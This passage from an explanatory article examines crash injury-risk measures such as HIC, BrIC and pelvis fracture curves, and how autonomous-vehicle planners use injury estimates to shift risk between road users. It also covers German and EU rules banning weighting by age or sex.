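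Amin (2025) reported an American rating test that used a threshold of 700, and the two dummies scored 246 and 200. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Frontal Impact Protocol* (2026), part of the rules for Europe's main crash ratings, gives a car full marks on this measure up to 500 and none at 700 or above.

Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues, in *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk* (2015), give a formula that NHTSA published in 1995 for the risk of a head injury rated serious or worse (AIS3+):

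risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3.39 + 200/HIC − 0.00372 × HIC))

At the American threshold of 700 this comes to 26%, so a car can pass with a considerable risk of serious head injury.

HIC rests on much less evidence than the decimal places in its formula suggest. It derives largely from experiments around 1960 that related the acceleration of cadavers' skulls to the onset of fractures. The researchers used skull fracture as a stand-in for brain injury because many people who fracture their skull are also concussed. Yoganandan and colleagues explain that engineers could apply the criterion directly to the dummy, without repeating each cadaver test on a dummy, because the dummy's head has the same mass as a human head.

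Mertz, Prasad and Nusholtz (1996), in *Head Injury Risk Assessment for Forehead Impacts*, later enlarged the set of skull tests, partly by counting some skulls more than once. If a skull had survived a mild blow before a harder one broke it, they added the mild blow as a test without a fracture. This is a reasonable use of scarce material, but two blows to one skull provide less information about how people differ than blows to two skulls. They had no new data on brain damage, so they left the brain injury curve unchanged.

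### Two head-injury measures against real crashes

HIC ignores rotation, which can stretch and tear brain tissue without breaking the skull. NHTSA developed the Brain Injury Criterion (BrIC) to measure this:

BrIC = √((ωx / 66.25)² + (ωy / 56.45)² + (ωz / 42.87)²)

The three ω terms are the head's peak rotation speeds about its three axes, in radians per second. The numbers below them are "critical velocities", which set how fast a rotation about each axis counts as dangerous. NHTSA's researchers based the risk curve on animal experiments. They scaled the animals' head movements to human size and ran them through computer models of the human brain to find how much strain was associated with injury.

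Mueller and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calculated both measures for 138 frontal crash tests at 64 km/h. In 17 "moderate overlap" tests, 40% of the car's width hit a deformable barrier, and in 121 "small overlap" tests, 25% hit a rigid one. They then searched a national sample of real crashes for similar damage and found 168 belted drivers in cars with good crash ratings whose crashes were at least as severe as the tests. Seventeen had AIS3+ head injuries. The table compares the drivers' weighted injury rate with the average risk calculated from each measure in the tests.

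| AIS3+ head injury | Moderate overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| HIC estimate | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| BrIC estimate | 27% | 32% |

BrIC's estimates were more than 20 times the real rate in moderate overlap crashes and about 7 times the real rate in small overlap crashes. HIC's estimates were much closer, at more than three times the real rate in one kind of crash and about half the real rate in the other. For injuries rated 4 or worse in small overlap crashes, HIC's estimate was 0.3% and the real rate was 3.4%.

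HIC also ranked the two kinds of crash in the wrong order, while BrIC ranked them correctly. But a car that compared BrIC's inflated estimates for its occupants with accurate ones for a pedestrian would still overstate the occupants' risk relative to the pedestrian's.

The comparison has weaknesses, but they don't explain why BrIC's estimates are too high. Most of the 17 injured drivers had been in crashes more severe than the tests, so the real rates should have been higher than the estimates. The real rates also include every kind of serious head injury, not only those from rotation. The real small overlap rate depends heavily on one driver, whose large sampling weight accounts for over a third of it. Without that driver, the rate would be about 3%, close to HIC's 2.5% and even further from BrIC's estimate.

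Mueller and colleagues could not explain why BrIC was so high. The dummy's head may rotate more than a person's would, or the animal results may not apply to people. BrIC was highest when the dummy's head was against an airbag, whereas at least ten of the 17 injured drivers seemed to have hit something harder.

### What happened to BrIC

Ten years later, Demma, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed Reformulation of Brain Injury Criteria (BrIC)*, still described BrIC as the leading candidate for a rotational measure in car regulation, even though it grossly overpredicts severe brain injury. They used a computer model of a monkey's brain to simulate old head-impact experiments on live monkeys and baboons, and worked out how much strain had caused injury. They concluded that the critical velocities should be 1.6 to 5.9 times higher for severe injuries, depending on how long the rotation lasts.

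The average BrIC in the small overlap tests was 0.69, which corresponds to about an 18% risk of an injury rated 4 or worse. Dividing it by the lower factor, 1.6, gives 0.43 and reduces the risk to about 5%, not far from the real rate of 3.4%. Dividing by 5.9 makes the risk almost zero. So no single correction is enough, and Demma and colleagues argue that a better measure has to include angular acceleration and duration.

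Crash-rating organisations have mostly moved to another measure, DAMAGE, which researchers at the University of Virginia developed. *New crash test metric can help address more types of brain injuries* (Mueller, 2025) explains that BrIC treats successive head movements as if they happened at once, while DAMAGE follows their timing. IIHS calculated DAMAGE for about 800 dummies and, in about 60 of them, found potentially harmful movements that HIC had missed. The institute began reporting the scores in 2025 but did not yet count them in its ratings. Euro NCAP deducts 20% of a car's head and neck score when DAMAGE reaches 0.42 and 40% when it reaches 0.47.

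NHTSA has continued to record BrIC in research tests. In a 2022 test at 40 km/h with two small female dummies, the BrIC values were 0.51 and 0.56. On the original curve, 0.51 corresponds to about a 14% risk of serious brain injury, while the driver's HIC of 84 corresponds to less than 1%.

### Ten pelvises

Head-injury curves describe an average head, and the studies behind them provide little information about variation between people. A study of the pelvis provides more. When a car stops suddenly, the lap belt presses on the front edges of the iliac wings, the two wide bones of the pelvis, and can break them. In *Female and Combined Male–Female Injury Risk Functions for the Anterior Pelvis*, Hanggi, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 iliac wings from ten women who had died aged 23 to 84. A machine pushed a stretched seat belt onto each bone at about one metre per second and recorded the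 force in newtons.

Fourteen wings broke at a known force, on average 4,240 N. The other six gave only a lower limit, usually because the belt tore first, and those limits averaged about 6,000 N, which shows why the analysis had to include them. The fitted curve for women is:

probability of fracture = 1 − e^(−(force / e^(9.577 − 0.017 × age))^2.121)

At age 30 the scale is e^9.067, or about 8,660 N. A force of 5,000 N is 0.577 of that. Raising 0.577 to the power 2.121 gives 0.312, so a 30-year-old woman's estimated risk of fracture is 1 − e^(−0.312), or 27%. The table repeats the calculation for older women and shows the forces at which 10% and 90% of women of each age would suffer a fracture.

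| Age | Fracture risk at 5,000 N | 10% break below | 90% break below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 3,000 N | 12,800 N |
| 50 | 47% | 2,100 N | 9,100 N |
| 70 | 73% | 1,500 N | 6,500 N |

The force that a pelvis can withstand falls by roughly half over forty years of aging. But among women of the same age, the force needed to break the pelvis is 4.3 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th. Because of this variation, a randomly chosen 70-year-old woman would have a stronger pelvis than a randomly chosen 30-year-old woman about one time in five.

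The raw results show the same thing. Two of the women were 66 years old and 167.6 cm tall, and their weights differed by less than 2 kg. With the belt in the same position, one woman's left wing broke at 6,418 N and the other's at 2,091 N. The 84-year-old's bones withstood more force than those of a 36-year-old woman.

The fourfold figure is rough. The 20 wings came from only ten women, and the two halves of one pelvis tend to be alike, so Hanggi and colleagues put the effective sample size between 10 and 20, though their model treats all 20 wings as independent. The highest force in any test was 9,096 N, so the 12,800 N in the table is extrapolated from the assumed Weibull distribution. Some of the spread also occurs within individual women. One woman's left wing broke at 2,154 N and her right at 5,201 N, perhaps because of the belt's position or the way the bone sat in its mounting. The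 true spread between women may therefore be less than fourfold, although differences as large as the one between the two 66-year-olds are hard to attribute to the apparatus.

The effect of age is also uncertain. A 70-year-old's pelvis could have anywhere from 31% to 82% of the strength of a 30-year-old's (95% interval). Height, weight and pelvis size did not predict the breaking point. Bone density did predict it in an earlier study of men's pelvises with the same equipment, but a car cannot measure an oncoming driver's bone density.

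### Why the interval doesn't show the spread

Graphs of injury risk usually show a shaded band around the curve. This band shows the uncertainty in the average curve, not the variation between people. If researchers tested 10,000 pelvises, the band would shrink almost to a line, but the strongest female pelvises would still withstand several times as much force as the weakest.

The risk curve rises gradually because 30-year-old women's pelvises break at different forces. If they all broke at exactly 7,000 N, the risk would be zero up to that force and then jump to 100%. A 27% risk at 5,000 N means that about 27% of these women have a pelvis that breaks below 5,000 N. Under a known force, most individual women have a risk close to either zero or 100%, and hardly any have a risk of 27%.

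The 20 drivers with brittle bones in the earlier example were in the same position. A real crash involves more chance, since nobody knows the exact force in advance.

### Sex, body mass and newer cars

Differences between men and women are smaller than the variation within either sex, and they depend on the injury. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) analysed American crashes from 2000 to 2022 for NHTSA in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*. They built 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types, and adjusted for up to 23 factors such as age and crash severity. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none.

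Craig and colleagues found that in frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury (MAIS2+) were 46% higher than men's, with a 95% interval from 18% to 81%. If a man's risk in some crash were 10%, a woman's would be about 14%. Women's odds of serious injury (MAIS3+) were 16% higher and their odds of death were 18% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The analysis includes people without seat belts. Records for about 68% of occupants were missing at least one piece of information, which the researchers filled in from similar cases.

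The best-known figure for belted occupants alone is much higher. Forman and colleagues reported in 2019 that belted women had a 73% greater risk of serious injury in frontal crashes than belted men. According to *Occupant Sex Equity and Vehicle Safety* (2026), experts have argued about this number ever since.

The estimated gap between women and men is smaller for deaths than for moderate injuries. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* compares drivers by using the front passenger in the same car as a control. Women between 20 and 40 were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age under matched conditions. For belted 25-year-old drivers in crashes from 2010 to 2020, the estimate was 4.7%, with an interval from 16% lower to 17% higher. NHTSA reports that the gap in deaths fell from 18% to 6.3% in vehicles from model years 2010 to 2020, and to 2.9%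 in those from 2015 to 2020. It isn't clear whether the gap in moderate injuries has narrowed as much, because the 46% figure is an average over two decades of crashes in cars of many ages. Women's odds of a moderate or worse foot or ankle injury in frontal crashes were more than double men's.

Women's higher injury rates may come from how they sit or how the belt and footwell load their bodies, as well as from any difference in bone strength. When Hanggi and colleagues combined their results with the earlier tests on men, they found no significant effect of sex on pelvis strength. But the data were too sparse to show that the sexes are equal. The interval ran from men's pelvises being about 42% weaker than women's to 34% stronger, and all the men were over 49.

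The effect of body mass also differs between laboratory tests and real crashes. Weight did not predict fracture in the pelvis tests, in which the machine applied force directly to bare bone. In real crashes, according to NHTSA, a body mass index of 30 or more was often associated with a significantly higher risk of injury, especially in frontal crashes. At the same speed, a heavier body has more energy for the belt to absorb, and soft tissue changes where the belt sits. A curve based on force on the bone omits both effects, so an estimate for a real occupant also needs a model of how much force that person's body would receive.

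Crash-test programs account for some of this variation by choosing whose tolerance to base their limits on. For the small female dummy, Euro NCAP sets the upper limit for chest compression at 34 mm in tests at 35 and 50 km/h, based on what a 65-year-old can tolerate. At 56 km/h the limit is 42 mm, based on what a 45-year-old can tolerate. NHTSA's *Advanced Anthropomorphic Test Devices Development and Implementation Plan* (2024) raises the possibility of separate thresholds for older occupants. A stricter limit makes a car safer for frail people without anyone having to know how frail a particular occupant is.

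## A driving planner that shifts risk between road users

The stricter crash-test limits protect frail occupants without moving danger onto anyone else. A driverless car's planner, however, can use injury estimates to decide which road user to expose to danger. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich that does this. A journal version of the paper followed in February 2023. The planner's code and formulas are public, so anyone can see where each estimate enters the decision.

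### From a forecast to a risk

At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths, called trajectories, by combining different sideways movements with different movements along the road. It then estimates the risk each trajectory poses to each road user.

The collision probability comes from a neural network, which *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) explains in more detail. The network receives up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it forecasts where that road user will most likely be and how uncertain this is. Each forecast is a bivariate normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve over the road surface. The planner adds up the part of the curve that the car's own outline would cover at that moment.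 It uses three such curves, for the other vehicle's centre, front and rear, to allow for that vehicle's length.

A small error in the width of the curve can greatly change the probability of a collision. Suppose the forecast puts a cyclist 1.5 metres from the side of the car, with a sideways standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A collision then requires the cyclist to stray three standard deviations towards the car, which has a probability of 0.13%. If the standard deviation is really 0.55 metres, the probability is 0.32%, more than twice as high. At 0.7 metres, it is 1.6%, twelve times as high.

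The harm estimate starts from delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. For road user A in a collision with road user B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed of one road user relative to the other, and the masses determine how the change in velocity is divided between the two. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6.

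A logistic formula converts delta-v into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle the collision affects. Geisslinger and his colleagues fitted one set of coefficients for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists, using NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes. They deliberately left out age and other personal characteristics.

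Police-reported crashes miss many pedestrians who walk away with bruises, so the curve for unprotected people may be too high, like the early pedestrian curves. The planner also has no data on how many people are in another car or where they are sitting, so a car carrying a family counts the same as a car with only a driver. The formula also gives some harm when delta-v is zero, which Geisslinger considers unimportant because two objects at a standstill don't collide. But a car's delta-v is also close to zero when it hits a cyclist, as in the example above, so the formula slightly overstates the danger to the people in the car.

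Risk is the collision probability multiplied by H. A trajectory has a different risk at every moment, and these risks can't simply be added, because a cyclist who is in the car's way at one moment is likely to be in its way a tenth of a second later. The planner therefore keeps only the highest value:

R = maximum over time of (p × H)

If H stays the same, the chance of harm over the whole manoeuvre is at least this high. Driving beside a cyclist for three seconds can count as no riskier than passing them in half a second at the same distance.

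### Combining the risks into one cost

The planner first checks each trajectory against a maximum acceptable risk. If at least one trajectory stays below the limit, the planner rejects those above it. In the paper's example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind. Among the trajectories that pass, it chooses the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, discomfort and lack of progress towards the destination. If none passes, it minimises risk alone.

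The risk cost combines four ethical principles. In the corrected form that Geisslinger's dissertation gives, with n for the number of road users, it is:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

| Term | What it measures | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| J_B, total risk | The average risk per road user | Sum of all R, divided by n |
| J_E, equality | How unequal the risks are | Average difference in R between two road users |
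| J_M, worst-off | The greatest harm anyone would suffer if hit, however unlikely | (highest H)^γ, with γ at least 1 |
| J_R, responsibility | The risk to people who helped cause the danger | Sum of r × R, with r from 0 to just under 1 |

The weights w set how much each principle counts. A cyclist who runs a red light would receive an r above zero, and because of the minus sign, the planner would then give less weight to that cyclist's risk. Drivers of motor vehicles always receive a small r because the mass of their vehicles makes traffic more dangerous. The paper leaves the exact values of r to later research.

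The last term in the 2022 preprint contains J_B, but the text shows that it should be J_R. As printed, it would cancel the total-risk term. Making that correction isn't enough, because J_B is an average and the preprint's J_R is a sum. With five road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.2 in J_B. If one of them has an r of 0.5, the preprint's version subtracts 0.5, leaving a weight of −0.3. The total-risk and responsibility terms together would then reward the car for endangering that person. The dissertation divides J_R by n, so the weight is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is still positive.

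Geisslinger combines several principles because following any one of them alone can lead to a decision most people would reject. The dissertation illustrates this with three choices between two people's risks, using a scale on which 1 is the worst possible harm.

| Option A | Option B | Favours A | Favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other none | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | Equality, worst-off |
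| Both certainly suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other none | Equality | Total risk, worst-off |
| Both are certainly hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off | Total risk, equality |

Estimation errors affect these terms in different ways. The worst-off term ignores collision probability, so a bad forecast of where people will be can't distort it. But it magnifies errors in the harm estimate. If γ were 3, doubling H would make the term eight times as large.

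### The test in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner, which weighted total risk, equality and the worst-off equally, with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed scripts and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out responsibility.

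Most of the risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but other people's risks were much lower, especially those of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The paper describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car that lowered their risk by more than it raised the car's.

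The advantage for vulnerable road users was much less clear in the collisions that actually happened in the simulations, where the ethical and selfish planners caused these road users similar amounts of harm. The authors attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of collisions.

That discrepancy deserves more attention than the main result. A planner that minimises its own estimate of risk will nearly always score well on that estimate, even if the estimate is wrong. The simulated collisions are a partial check, because the scripts determined whether the car hit anyone, whatever the neural network had forecast. But the severity of those collisions was calculated with the same formula the planner had used to steer the car. If the formula overstated the harm to cyclists by half, the test would not reveal it. Since the scripted cyclists never braked or swerved,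 the test also can't show how often real ones would have been hit.

The authors acknowledge most of these limits. They modelled only the uncertainty in forecasting other people's movements, and left out errors in the sensors and in control of the car. They warn that any bias in the risk model automatically affects the ethical decision. They leave open the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should agree on. For the dissertation, Geisslinger designed an online survey with nine choices like those in the table above, to derive weights from the answers. The authors accept that perfect solutions will probably never exist, but argue that developers should start building ethical considerations into the software anyway.

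### Two errors that reverse a choice

Geisslinger's dissertation describes a self-driving car in the middle lane, with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left protects the cyclist but endangers the car's passenger. Suppose the planner estimates that 40% of collisions with the cyclist would seriously injure them, and 20% of collisions with the lorry would seriously injure the passenger. The numbers in the table are invented and apply to 10,000 such situations.

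| | Stay near the cyclist | Move towards the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated collisions with the cyclist | 4 | 1 |
| Estimated collisions with the lorry | 1 | 3 |
| Serious injuries if the estimates are right | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| If lorry collisions are really twice as likely | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| If the passenger's true injury rate is twice as high | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| If both are true | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The planner moves the car towards the lorry. That choice would still be correct with either error alone, but with both, the passenger's true risk is four times the estimate. The move then prevents 1.2 serious injuries to cyclists and causes 1.6 to passengers.

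The equality term doesn't prevent this. With equal weights, the total-risk and equality terms together come to 2.3 for the path near the cyclist and 0.7 for the path near the lorry on the planner's estimates, but 2.0 and 3.4 on the true figures. The planner therefore still chooses the path near the lorry, although the path near the cyclist has the lower true total. The worst-off term is the same for both paths, because moving sideways changes how likely each collision is but not how severe the harm would be.

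As in the earlier overtaking example, underestimating every risk by the same factor wouldn't change which side of the lane the planner favours. But the car might overtake when it should have stayed behind, because the true risk could exceed the maximum while the estimate did not.

Twofold errors occur easily. In the cyclist forecast, a standard deviation that was 10% too small halved the estimated collision probability. The Head Injury Criterion was off by a factor of about two or more in real frontal crashes.

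### A planner that minimises predicted injury

*Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner designed at Tsinghua University for the last second before a crash. The planner considers 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of acceleration or braking with one of five steering positions. For each action, a physical model predicts the delta-v, the collision angle and the point of impact on each vehicle. A neural network then estimates the probability of four levels of injury to the driver. The planner combines these probabilities into one score and chooses the action with the lowest score.

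The researchers trained the network on 5,942 American crashes between two sedans. It uses nine inputs, including seat-belt use, the ratio of the vehicles' masses, and the driver's age and sex, which the Munich planner excludes. It assigned the correct injury level in 81.9% of cases. Wang and colleagues compare this with 52.3% to 62.5% for earlier regression models, but they caution in their methods section that results from different crash datasets aren't directly comparable.

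Accuracy of this kind also doesn't measure calibration. Few drivers in the data had severe injuries, so the researchers added artificial examples of the rarer injury levels for training. This helps a network recognise severe injuries, but can also cause the network to overestimate how common they are, as oversampling did with pedestrian deaths. A planner needs calibrated probabilities because it multiplies them by weights for severity.

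To test the planner, the researchers reconstructed 200 real crashes and let it take over from the human driver at different moments. When it controlled one car from half a second before impact, it reduced that driver's injury score by a median of 29.4%. When it controlled both cars and they could communicate, it avoided 55.5% of the crashes.

In some of the other cases, the planner shifted risk from one driver to the other. In one, the planner minimised only its own driver's injuries. It turned a frontal collision into a side impact, which lowered its driver's score by 22.1% and raised the other driver's by 19.6%. In another, it minimised injuries to both drivers. One car was travelling at about 80 km/h at night, and neither driver had noticed the other. The planner slowed the fast car and turned it slightly to the left, so that the strong structures at its front absorbed more of the impact.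 Its driver's score fell by 63.6%, the other driver's rose by 23.1%, and the total fell by 40.6%.

These percentages imply that the fast car's driver began with a score nearly three times as high as the other driver's, and that the manoeuvre lowered it by between seven and eight times as much as it raised the other driver's. A fourfold error of the kind that reversed the choice between the cyclist and the lorry would not reverse this one. If the other driver's injuries after the manoeuvre were twice as bad as predicted, the total would still fall, but only by about 8%.

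The planner that protects only its own driver is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues point out that if it could choose between hitting a car and hitting pedestrians, it would turn towards the pedestrians, because hitting them would not injure the driver. Their network estimates only drivers' injuries, and they recommend including everyone's.

They also acknowledge that using the same network to choose the action and measure the benefit may exaggerate the benefit, because the planner tends to pick actions whose injuries the network underestimates. They suggest training two independent networks, one to choose the action and one to estimate the injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues could have tested the Munich planner similarly, by estimating harm with a second formula fitted to different crashes.

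### Impact direction and sensing errors

Older injury models usually covered one type of crash, such as a frontal impact. If a planner switches between such models, its risk estimate can jump when the predicted angle changes by a few degrees. McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, in *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, avoided this with a single model in which risk changes smoothly with the direction of the force. The model is based on American crash investigations from 2001 to 2019 and estimates the probability of MAIS3+ and MAIS5+ injuries to adult occupants in any crash without a rollover.

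Waymo lists the model among its research, and Scanlon, who co-wrote it, also worked on the company's crash simulations. The model doesn't cover pedestrians or cyclists. *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, by Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, presents a later model, also listed by Waymo, that estimates injuries to motorcyclists hit by cars from any direction. With separate models for occupants, motorcyclists and pedestrians, a developer can estimate almost anyone's risk. But the models come from different crash records, so they may not be equally well calibrated.

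Even a perfect injury model needs accurate data on where the other vehicle is. Galloway's Virginia Tech thesis, *Assessing Effects of Object Detection Performance on Simulated Crash Outcomes* (2023), measured the sensing errors of an experimental self-driving car. The car stood still on a test road while another car, tracked by precise satellite positioning, drove through common intersection conflicts. Along the direction with the larger error, the median error in the other car's position was about half a metre in the rear-end scenario, 2 metres when an oncoming car turned left across the path, and 4.6 metres when the other car crossed from the side. In one left-turn scenario, a tenth of the heading errors exceeded 35 degrees. Many of the largest position errors occurred when the system failed to combine its camera and radar data.

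Galloway then simulated 2,100 evasive manoeuvres, half with perfect sensing and half with the measured errors. McMurry's model was used to estimate the risk of MAIS3+ injury to a belted 40-year-old man in each car. The errors changed the average estimated risk in the self-driving car by between 0 and 6.2 percentage points, depending on the scenario and manoeuvre. The estimate was usually too high but sometimes too low, which Galloway considers the greater safety concern. In one head-on conflict, the predicted collision was almost fully frontal with perfect sensing, but the measured errors shifted the predicted impact towards a corner of the car and lowered the estimated risk by three percentage points.

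For a car that shifts risk, the more worrying finding is that the errors changed the estimates much more for the driver of the self-driving car than for the other driver, so they don't cancel out when a planner compares the two. The simulations also used median errors, so they understate the worst cases. In crossing traffic, a tenth of the position errors exceeded nine metres, about twice the median. However, Galloway tested one system under artificial conditions, and better sensors would reduce the problem. Braking early would also help, because at lower speeds all the risks fall and the direction of impact matters less.

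### Planners in 2026

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertainty about a collision with its severity more carefully than the Munich planner does. The Munich planner multiplies one collision probability by one harm value at each moment. The newer method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles, for example at the front, centre and rear, and gives every pair of circles its own severity formula. It then averages severity over all the positions, angles and speeds that the forecast allows. If the car might hit either the front or the door of another car, the method weights each possibility by its probability.

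The circles extend beyond the vehicles' real outlines, so the method always overestimates the collision probability. This is deliberate, and it is the safer error for a car that only has to keep its distance, but it is less clearly safe for a car that is choosing whom to endanger, because the circles may exaggerate the size of a long lorry more than that of a bicycle. The demonstration bases severity on kinetic energy, which is fast to calculate but isn't a probability of injury. Nobody can check its calibration until someone links it to injury records.

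The collective-risk planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues ran in 683 scenarios also accounts for how well other road users can predict what the self-driving car will do. A driver who has the car in a blind spot can predict its next move less well than the car can predict the driver's. The planner merged into a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict the car well, and waited for a larger gap when it assumed they couldn't. An altruistic version, which ignored the car's own risk, produced the highest total risk because it shifted so much risk onto the car.

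Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner considers risk only from its own car's point of view. That is a fair criticism of its forecasts, which don't include what other drivers can predict. But they are wrong to say that the planner also ignores differences in severity between two people in the same collision, because its formulas give each party its own delta-v and use different harm curves for protected and unprotected people.

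The newer planner also has weaknesses. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. The other road users again followed fixed paths, and the researchers again measured the planner's success with its own risk formula. Four years after the Munich preprint, the published tests don't show whether planners of this kind reduce injuries.

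### The objection to combining principles

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the Munich planner in the same journal that had published the planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

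The worst-off principle can go wrong when it is applied outside its original context. Geisslinger and colleagues derive it from John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, where the worst-off are the people with the poorest prospects in life. In the planner, the worst-off person is whoever would suffer the greatest harm in a collision, even if that collision is extremely unlikely. A cyclist at a safe distance can therefore count as the worst-off while someone else faces nearly all the danger.

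The Munich group doesn't appear to have published a reply. In a dissertation submitted later in 2023, Geisslinger accepts that the principles conflict and treats this as a reason to use several of them. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint, since people's moral views also conflict. But the outcome of each conflict then depends on the weights, and a planner with different weights could move the same car towards a different person. Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on such dilemmas. According to Hölzer's (2025) review of it, *Enter Technico*, their message is that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save.

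### Cars on the road

No company appears to have said publicly that its cars on the road plan this way. The Google and Waymo patents show that developers have considered adding up probabilities and harms, but a patent doesn't show what a car's software does, and companies rarely publish their planners' cost functions.

The closest public account of a car on sale concerns BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW estimated the system's remaining risk during development and for regulatory approval. The engineers measured how often components failed, modelled how often dangerous situations arise and how badly people would be hurt, and combined these in simulations. McMurry and colleagues similarly propose using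 their injury model to evaluate self-driving systems. Judging a whole design this way requires an accurate estimate of total risk, but the car doesn't have to weigh one person's injuries against another's while it drives.

A car can still shift risk between road users when its planner doesn't use injury estimates. For example, a fixed rule to leave 1.5 metres beside every cyclist moves the car towards oncoming traffic by the same amount whether the oncoming vehicle is a motorcycle or a lorry.

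## Rules against weighing people by age or sex

The Munich planner's injury formulas leave out age and sex, as an official German code recommends. The code comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives appointed by the transport minister. For crashes that the car can no longer avoid, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save others. Under the rule, general programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

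The ban covers "constitution" as well as age, so a car may not estimate a person's frailty from their age or from a walking stick.

The commission reconciles its ban on offsetting victims with its permission to reduce injuries by distinguishing when the decision is made. A car choosing between identifiable people must not trade one life for another, but when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be hurt. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk. Software that minimises the number of victims could be justified on the same grounds, if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

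That condition is hard to meet. Suppose new software gives cyclists more room and moves cars slightly closer to oncoming traffic. Someone who cycles as much as they drive probably gains, but someone who only drives loses. On a strict reading, the software meets the condition only if its other effects make up for the drivers' loss and leave everyone equally better off.

### From the code to the law

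In May 2021 the Bundestag, the German parliament, passed the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), usually called the law on autonomous driving. It amended the Road Traffic Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). Section 1e of the amended act requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person's life or another's, the system must provide for "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (in translation).

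The clause on accident avoidance is narrower than rule 9. It doesn't list the characteristics or mention offsetting victims or protecting uninvolved people. It also bans weighting only when the danger to life is unavoidable. A car that could pass a cyclist at one metre or two could also stay behind, so the ban arguably doesn't cover the everyday choices that shift small amounts of risk.

The version of the Act amended in May 2026 keeps the clause. The clause applies to driverless vehicles in approved areas, not to systems like BMW's traffic-jam pilot, which can ask the driver to take over. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), BMW and Mercedes-Benz announced in early 2026 that they would drop such systems because of high costs and low demand.

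The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as adopted, prohibits "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to life is unavoidable. It also prohibits the car from putting the lives of people inside it above the lives of people outside. Under the next point, the car's strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account. The EU has since amended the regulation, most recently in a version dated March 2026. German parliamentary researchers reported in May that manufacturers could still get EU approval only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

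An expert group advising the European Commission had already recommended going beyond equal treatment. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) suggest comparing the harm each type of road user suffers with the time they spend on the road. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of harm, regulators could require cars to give them more space, even if this leaves less for other road users. Total harm to those other users must not rise above its current level.

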